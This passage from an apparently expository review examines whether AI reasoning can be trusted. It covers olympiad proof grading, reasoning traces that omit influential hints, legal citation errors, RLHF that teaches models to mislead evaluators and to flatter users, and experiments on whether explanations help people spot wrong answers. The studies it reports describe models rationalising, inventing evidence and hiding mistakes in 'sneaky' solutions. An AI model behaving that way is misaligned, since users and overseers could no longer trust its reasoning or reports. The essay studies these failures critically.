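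Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to mark the work, giving each a correct solution and the marking scheme. Two of them gave o1-pro and o3-mini between 17 and 21 points, and the third, o4-mini, gave them 11 to 13. Clear writing cannot fully explain the models' marks, because o3-mini gave its highest mark, 23.8, to QwQ, whose solutions the human judges often found chaotic and scored at 1.2.

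#### Proofs in 2026

Those scores are out of date as a measure of ability. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under a standard that gave no points to a proof with an essential gap. The developers ran that test themselves, using a different model to audit each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

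Better models still produce flawed proofs that look convincing. The Nemotron system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its internal checker and a separate jury of models had both credited those two proofs. The internal checker was right about the other four, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to trust it on these two as well.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured this weakness more directly. They planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 American problems, each error designed to cost a set number of points, and compared the marks of models and experts. Their measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is

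1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement counts as the square of the difference in marks. A gap of six points therefore weighs 36 times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models that had the reference solution and the marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them. In a closer comparison of four models with these aids, three gave an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points too many out of seven, and the fourth gave 0.7 too few. The sample covers only six problems, and errors that people plant may be easier or harder to find than those a model makes. But the drop without a reference solution matters for advice, because a user who already had the correct solution would not need to ask.

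Researchers who run these contests for models still rely on human graders. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an automated grader for the 2026 USA olympiad, followed by a manual review of every solution. In another competition, the organisers did not tell the official graders that some entries came from AI, to avoid biasing their marks.

#### What a proof checker adds

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof's logic without relying on the judgment of a human or model grader. A person or model rewrites the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps, so a confident tone or calling a step "trivial" does not affect the result.

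On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found it.

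Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because nobody could have checked 722 research papers in a day and more mistakes may surface. OpenAI also selected the manuscripts from the model's work on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the published set may be better than the model's usual output. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without a Lean version, which made up more than half, and wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

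A Lean proof can still mislead if its formal statement differs from what the paper claims in English, or if it assumes too much. The same problem can arise in the limitation example from English law. If someone entered "six years run from discovery" as an assumption, a proof checker would accept the client's advice, because the conclusion follows from that assumption. A person still has to check the premises, since machine checking guarantees only that the argument is valid.

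### Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led to the answer. Asking the model whether its explanation is faithful would only produce another explanation, so researchers usually add something to the prompt that changes the answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 explain what actually influenced their answers. In one version, the models saw a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). They then tended to choose (A) on new questions. The pattern had helped to produce these answers, but the models rationalised them with arguments that did not mention it. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

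Reasoning models write much longer traces, but these can still omit information that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hints and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but the 2026 finding described earlier, that answers are often settled before the trace reaches them, suggests that traces still don't fully reflect how models reach their answers.

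Two cases in *RAudit* show why faithfulness and good reasoning need separate tests. In one, Llama calculated 45 but answered 50, and stated in its trace that it was following the user's suggestion. The trace was faithful, but the reason was bad and few readers would be persuaded by it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the fees on a house sale exceeded a budget by $9,500, although the hint had given $11,403. The auditor then politely asked whether the calculation had missed a setup fee. The model agreed, added a fee that was not in the problem, and arrived at $11,403. It did not invent the fee unaided, but someone who saw only the final version would find a plausible fee that explained the total and no sign that the total had come first.

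Stated reasons sometimes match behaviour. Chun and Elkins required each response to include a list of the facts ignored as inadmissible. When the prompt contained an emotional story, 54% of responses listed emotional content, compared with 5% when it contained a neutral passage. The stories did not shift the decisions. This match is encouraging, but the task had explicit rules and a form that asked for this information.

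These tests are more useful for predicting a model's next piece of advice than for judging a single one. A lawyer who finds the model's reasons good in one case may expect it to apply the same reasons in the next. That expectation is unfounded if the order of the options or a hint in the question produced the first answer.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Many legal and medical arguments rest on citations, and the easiest failure to detect is a source that does not exist. Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited nonexistent sources, especially on problems it could not solve, where a reader most needed support for the argument. All four of its attempts at the last olympiad problem cited works that the graders could not find. The researchers suspect that the model learned to cite sources while training with internet access, and that without access it produced text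 that looked like citations.

Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they search a database before answering and can cite the documents they retrieve. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. One answer relied on the test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

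A check that only confirms the case exists would pass that answer. To catch the error, the reader has to open the decision, find the passage and know how later courts have treated it, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The researchers ran their tests in 2024 and the products have changed since, so the percentages may not describe current versions. The scoring rule is still useful, because it counts a real but irrelevant citation as a failure.

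### Does reasoning training reduce factual errors?

Most reasoning training uses mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check the answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that whether this training also makes models more reliable on facts depends on how developers do it. They compared reasoning models with versions that lacked the training, or with closely related models, on two large sets of short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

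| Reasoning training | Effect on factual accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Rose for all four models on both sets | DeepSeek: 23.8% to 28.5% on the harder set |
| Reinforcement learning only | Fell in five of six comparisons | MiMo-7B: 45.4% to 15.5% on the easier set |
| Imitation only, usually of a stronger model | Average fell for all five models | Llama 3.1 8B: 35.2% to 25.6% on average |

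Reasoning training has raised factual accuracy in some models and lowered it in others. Accuracy can fall without a rise in false statements, because a model that admits ignorance more often would also score lower. The comparisons date from May 2025, and developers have changed their methods since. Even so, these comparisons are evidence against the assumption that a model that gets better at mathematics must also get more reliable on facts.

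Yao and colleagues describe two patterns behind the losses. In "flaw repetition", a model repeats the same mistake in several differently worded lines of reasoning. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer does not follow from the reasoning trace. A reader who checks the trace could catch a mismatch fairly easily. Flaw repetition may be more persuasive, because several versions of one mistake can look like independent checks.

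### From mathematics to law and medicine

Language models have made progress on olympiad proofs, where feedback is unusually good. Each problem contains all the information the solver needs, experts mostly agree on the marks, and a proof assistant can check a formal version of the proof. Ospanov and colleagues point out that marking schemes and reference solutions exist for olympiads but not for most real applications, such as the review of new theorems. Research mathematics lacks some of these advantages, and law and medicine lack more.

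A client who asks a model a legal question may leave out the fact that decides the case. For example, someone who does not know that deeds follow different rules has no reason to mention that the contract was a deed. Similarly, a physician has to decide which of a patient's symptoms matter before deducing anything from them. The rules in law and medicine also change, and a model may have learned an old one. Skill at long chains of deduction does little to fix these problems and may make the answer look more thorough.

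Some of the skill probably carries over. A model that is better at noticing contradictions should notice them in a contract as well as in a proof, and the first row of the table shows that some forms of reasoning training also improve factual recall. But the size of the benefit has to be measured with tests in the field itself. Even allowing for their uneven design, the hint experiments suggest how far off an estimate from mathematics might be.

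Even a test in the right field would not show how often people accept wrong advice. Suppose two legal research tools each answer 5% of questions incorrectly. One tends to invent case names, which a trainee discovers within minutes. The other cites real cases but slightly misstates what they decided, and a partner signs the advice letter without noticing the error. A benchmark would rank the tools as equal, although clients would receive far more bad advice from the second.

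Correct reasoning can also fail to convince readers. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Some of those manuscripts may well contain correct proofs, whereas o3-mini's solutions in 2025 were easy to read but almost worthless.

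## Training experiments on convincing and being right

Developers who train a model on human approval usually want correct answers, but raters can only reward what looks correct to them. A wrong answer earns as much approval as a correct one if raters can't see the error. Training could therefore unintentionally make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

### How approval rewards hidden errors

RLHF usually trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to predict how they would rate a new answer.

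Suppose 50% of a model's answers to legal questions are correct, 30% contain an obvious mistake, and 20% contain a hidden one. Raters reject the answers with obvious mistakes and approve the rest. The table shows what happens if training triples the ratio of approved to rejected answers, and if it eliminates rejected answers.

| | Before training | Odds tripled | Rejected answers eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
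| Right | 50% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Wrong, obvious mistake | 30% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Wrong, hidden mistake | 20% | 25% | 28.6% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 40% | 66.7% | 100% |

The model becomes more accurate, so the developer has good reason to think the training worked. But hidden mistakes also become more common, because some of the probability lost by obvious mistakes shifts to them. When the odds are tripled, users accept 25 errors in every 100 answers, up from 20.

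Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this kind of change. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks,

new share − old share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

p is the share of answers with the trait before training. Each answer has weight e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training. The average weight is m₁ for answers with the trait, m₀ for answers without it, and Z for all answers. In the middle column, approved answers have weight 3 and rejected ones have weight 1. For hidden mistakes, p is 0.2, m₁ is 3, m₀ is 2.25 and Z is 2.4, so their share rises by five percentage points.

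The formula also shows when training on approval is safe. If raters caught most of the hidden mistakes, m₁ would fall below m₀ and training would make those mistakes rarer. If the model almost never made such mistakes before training, p would be close to zero and training would have little to amplify. Real training methods only approximate the idealised run that the formula describes, so it cannot be used to determine how large the effect is in practice.

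### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the passage. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

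The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, an average of 34.

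| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Change in overall approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. The 2025 conference abstract by Wen and colleagues reports that the false positive rate (acceptance of wrong advice) rose "by 24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming. The table shows that these are percentage points. Both rates rose by about 60% in relative terms.

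The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The gap between how often evaluators accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones probably shrank by more than 24.1 points. About half of the reading model's answers were wrong, so the greater acceptance of wrong answers should have raised overall approval by around 12 points. It rose by only 6.0, which suggests that evaluators also accepted fewer right answers. This is a rough inference, because the researchers measured acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

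Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on outputs produced after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those produced before it (540 seconds).

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Programs also became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests.

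For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good explanations. Evaluators often said they were unsure. The result supports the selection argument, since the effect depended largely on what the reward could detect.

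### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the result may come from serious bugs in the training setup. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. An appendix to the original paper lists the specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the main text does not discuss the omission.

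The model in training did not receive the full passage either, because the code cut each passage to its opening, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these openings, and it rated 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient to determine the right answer. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and make the guess sound good. When the critics reran the original training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

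They then repeated the general-reward version, but gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked the model to reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas in the original setup it had slipped while the reward rose.

When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, but missing information cannot fully explain the earlier decline, since changing the model and instructions was enough to stop it. The critics did not test those two changes separately.

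They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes were. In the original study, people accepted more wrong answers while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The same could happen with a model that had become more accurate. If half of the original model's answers were wrong and people accepted 46.7% of those, they accepted about 23 errors per 100 answers. They would accept fewer errors from a model that was wrong 30% of the time, unless they accepted more than about 78% of its wrong answers. So the corrected training probably reduced accepted errors, even if it also made each mistake more persuasive.

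The critics did not rerun the specific-reward version or the programming task. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They expect these flaws to explain part of the programming result but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate human raters, who have too little time to check a long text. They add that many developers without large computing budgets also shorten their inputs. They consider the misleading behaviour unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

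The reply is right about intent, but its comparison with hurried raters is weak. A rater with three minutes can search for a quotation or skim the relevant page, while a reward model without the passage can do neither. In the earlier research the reply cites, judges who could not read the passage had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, but here an invented quotation carried no penalty.

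The reading experiment is still useful evidence that training against a reward that cannot detect errors can produce arguments that mislead people, even when they have the source in front of them. It is a poor guide to how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming experiment is better evidence on that question because its reward measured something real, though incompletely, and that reward matched the evaluators' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (0.63). But the experiment had only ten evaluators, its models were far weaker than current ones, and nobody has repeated it without the shortened problems.

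### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by supporting what the user already believes. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistaken view or otherwise seeks approval in unwanted ways. In the limitation example, a client who thought the six years ran from discovery might rate an answer that agreed with them higher than one that corrected them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's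 chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers then compared a convincing reply that endorsed it with a truthful one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less often for harder misconceptions.

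Those raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their choices are better evidence of persuasion than of a liking for flattery. The researchers had also used a reward model to select each false reply from 4,096 attempts, so the raters would probably have chosen ordinary false replies less often.

During reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased, including praise for work the user liked and repetition of the user's mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, repetition of mistakes declined. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions, while other models defend wrong answers.

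More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a true claim, from agreement with claims that needed correction. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

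The gap was often, but not always, largest where agreement was appropriate. On false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge therefore seem to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general even when the ratings are sound. If most users in the data make true claims, raters will rightly favour answers that agree with them.

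A small preference can still affect training, because the formula from Shapira and colleagues depends on whether agreeing with a false belief earns more reward than correcting it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy rising during training, but this does not remove the sycophancy a model already had.

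Some developers also use language models as raters, which can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with judges instructed to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause this problem, and among randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Agreement can also increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

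### Feedback from users

Users rate answers to their own questions and may want a particular answer to be true, whereas paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. Users also tend to give feedback before they know whether the advice worked, and the client in the limitation example might not find out for years.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model overly agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which the company blames training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. One company's diagnosis of one release isolates the cause less well than an experiment would, but this case involved a real product. Chandna and colleagues, who question how often training on paid raters' judgements produces misleading behaviour, accept that optimising for user feedback has done so in deployed systems.

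The withdrawal is weaker evidence about persuasive but flawed reasoning. Excessive praise is easy to recognise once people compare conversations, but perhaps only a lawyer would notice a false premise in a careful legal argument. OpenAI noticed the excessive praise after release, but that is little reassurance that a developer would notice the false premise.

### Training models to be easier to check

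Rewarding only correct answers avoids the incentive to persuade raters, but it does not produce arguments that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution took longer to judge whether it was correct and made more mistakes.

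The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human reader. Training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
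3. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky role trains the verifier on hidden mistakes, which ordinary approval training does not do. The helpful role must then produce solutions that still convince a verifier trained to look for them.

Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and more often correct. But they were less accurate than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Training also depended on the verifier's size, measured by training computation. It worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, became unstable with one ten times smaller than that, and produced solutions that were hard to check when the verifier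 was as large as the prover.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. They stopped each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This is the simplest case of the selection argument, although the reader was a small model and not a person. Retraining the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it generally made it harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions. The researchers warn that this pilot had design flaws.

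Using the method to build a model that is easy to check also produces one that is good at hiding mistakes, which is a risk in itself. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler with each round, and people appeared to catch fewer of them, though that result comes from another flawed pilot study.

It may be possible to make a model's solutions readable without reducing their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the solution into a readable proof. The summaries of reasoning traces in commercial systems are only superficially similar, because the second model would have to be trained to make mistakes easier to find.

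The verifier also needs problems with known answers, which law and medicine often lack. A lawyer could write an answer key for questions about limitation periods, because a statute and a date usually determine the answer. But a question such as whether to accept a settlement may have no agreed answer.

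## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people judged solutions when they could see the working. To find out whether the working itself misleads people or they would have accepted the wrong answer anyway, researchers also have to show some participants the same answer without the working.

According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 review of similar experiments, in which explanations often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. Most of those explanations were scores or highlights showing which inputs had influenced the output. Language models instead write fluent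 arguments, which readers might find easier to check or harder to resist.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

Palod and colleagues divided high school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

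| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The table does not support the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. People who read a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other group. The abstract's same conclusion about one-sided explanations fits the results slightly better, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 3.8 points, compared with 13.6 for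 right answers.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the arguments for and against and, to a lesser extent, with the summary, although Palod and colleagues describe the arguments for and against as the only format with this effect. All four kinds of explanation lowered false trust, from 47.3% with the answer alone to between 40.9% and 43.9%, but in the text they attribute this reduction only to the arguments for and against.

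The experiment was too small to settle any of this, and the paper reports no significance tests. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, a gap of less than about 13 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The gains on right answers from traces and one-sided explanations are just above that threshold, but the changes on wrong answers are all below it. Each group would need roughly 670 people to have a good chance of detecting a true rise of 3.8 points.

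People accepted 54 of every 100 wrong answers without an argument and 58 with a one-sided one. At face value, the one-sided arguments seem to account for only about 4 of those 58 accepted errors.

Participants also said how well they knew each problem. When they thought they could not solve it, they judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, compared with 58.9% of answers with a trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did better without a trace, judging 80.0% of bare answers correctly, compared with 63.6% of answers with a trace. These subgroups are even smaller, so the reversal may be due to chance. But a trace could plausibly help readers who cannot solve the problem themselves and distract those who already know the answer.

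After each judgement, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for 56.5% of the actual traces. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Feeling that one understands how an AI reached an answer seems to be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. But participants were asked this question after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

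#### When the model predicts something uncertain

Marusich and colleagues' results were less favourable to explanations. They gave 320 people short profiles of real students or adults and asked them to predict whether the student had passed a course or the adult earned more than a certain amount. Each person made 20 predictions with advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each choice, all participants learned whether it was correct.

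The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not change noticeably (p = 0.44). People did follow the model more often with a neutral explanation than with only its prediction. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

A formula for decisions with two options shows how people can follow a model more without becoming more accurate:

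accuracy = r × acceptance of right advice + (1 − r) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

Here r is the share of advice that is right. If r is 0.7, accuracy rises by 0.7 points for each extra point of acceptance of right advice and falls by 0.3 points for each extra point of acceptance of wrong advice. Accuracy therefore stays level only if acceptance of wrong advice rises more than twice as much as acceptance of right advice. The unchanged accuracy in this experiment suggests that discrimination fell, although the researchers could have missed a small improvement.

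Explanations for predictions of this kind may also contain few errors for readers to catch, even when the prediction is wrong. An explanation may reasonably predict that a student will pass a class because they study regularly and have never failed one, but the student can still fail. Similarly, a physician can weigh the test results properly and still pick the wrong diagnosis. A wrong answer to a physics problem, by contrast, usually has a mistake in the working that a careful reader could find.

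That cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar result appeared in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which used general knowledge questions with definite answers. Palod and colleagues report that explanations in that study increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add that people rated the explained answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Asking fewer questions could itself be harmful. In the limitation example, the client might have discovered the false premise by asking what "accrued" means, but an argument that looks complete gives them less reason to ask.

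### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In 2026, the press reported that people follow about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which analysed data from 1,372 people across three main experiments. Participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

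Most participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale for each answer. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such answers with minimal scrutiny.

| Experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
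|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Across all experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers. This is lower than the 80% in the headlines because it includes participants who received incentives and feedback. It also includes the second experiment, in which people followed somewhat fewer wrong answers with or without a time limit.

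All of these percentages count only the puzzles for which the participant opened the chat, as Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). In the first experiment, participants opened it for 52.8% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles on which it was wrong, roughly half the reported rate.

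Even 42% overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and access to a chatbot that gave the wrong answer raised this by 14.3 points, to 68.5%. So only about a third of the wrong answers that people followed were additional errors. When the chatbot was right, access to it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 71.0%.

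Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the 25-point gain and the loss of about 15 points as results of consulting the AI. But both averages include puzzles for which participants did not open the chat, so the effect of reading an answer was probably larger.

The experiments are good evidence that people rely on a chatbot's wrong answers, but they do not show that its arguments cause this, because no group saw answers without a rationale. Someone in a hurry might have copied "10 cents" just as readily without one. The wrong answers also match what many people think at first. This may be why participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective.

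In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer after opening the chat, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the third experiment, participants reported their confidence on each puzzle separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

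#### Incentives and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who opened the chat, discrimination was 7.6 points without the rewards and feedback and 34.5 points with them. People also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it wrote.

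Part of the improvement came from people thinking harder in general. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 64.2% with incentives and feedback and 42.4% without them. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, accuracy was 45.5% with incentives and feedback and 30.7% without them. Participants who had incentives and feedback were thus about 19 points less accurate with a misleading chatbot than with no chatbot, compared with about 12 points for the other group. The difference between these gaps may be chance, but incentives and feedback clearly did not remove the harm.

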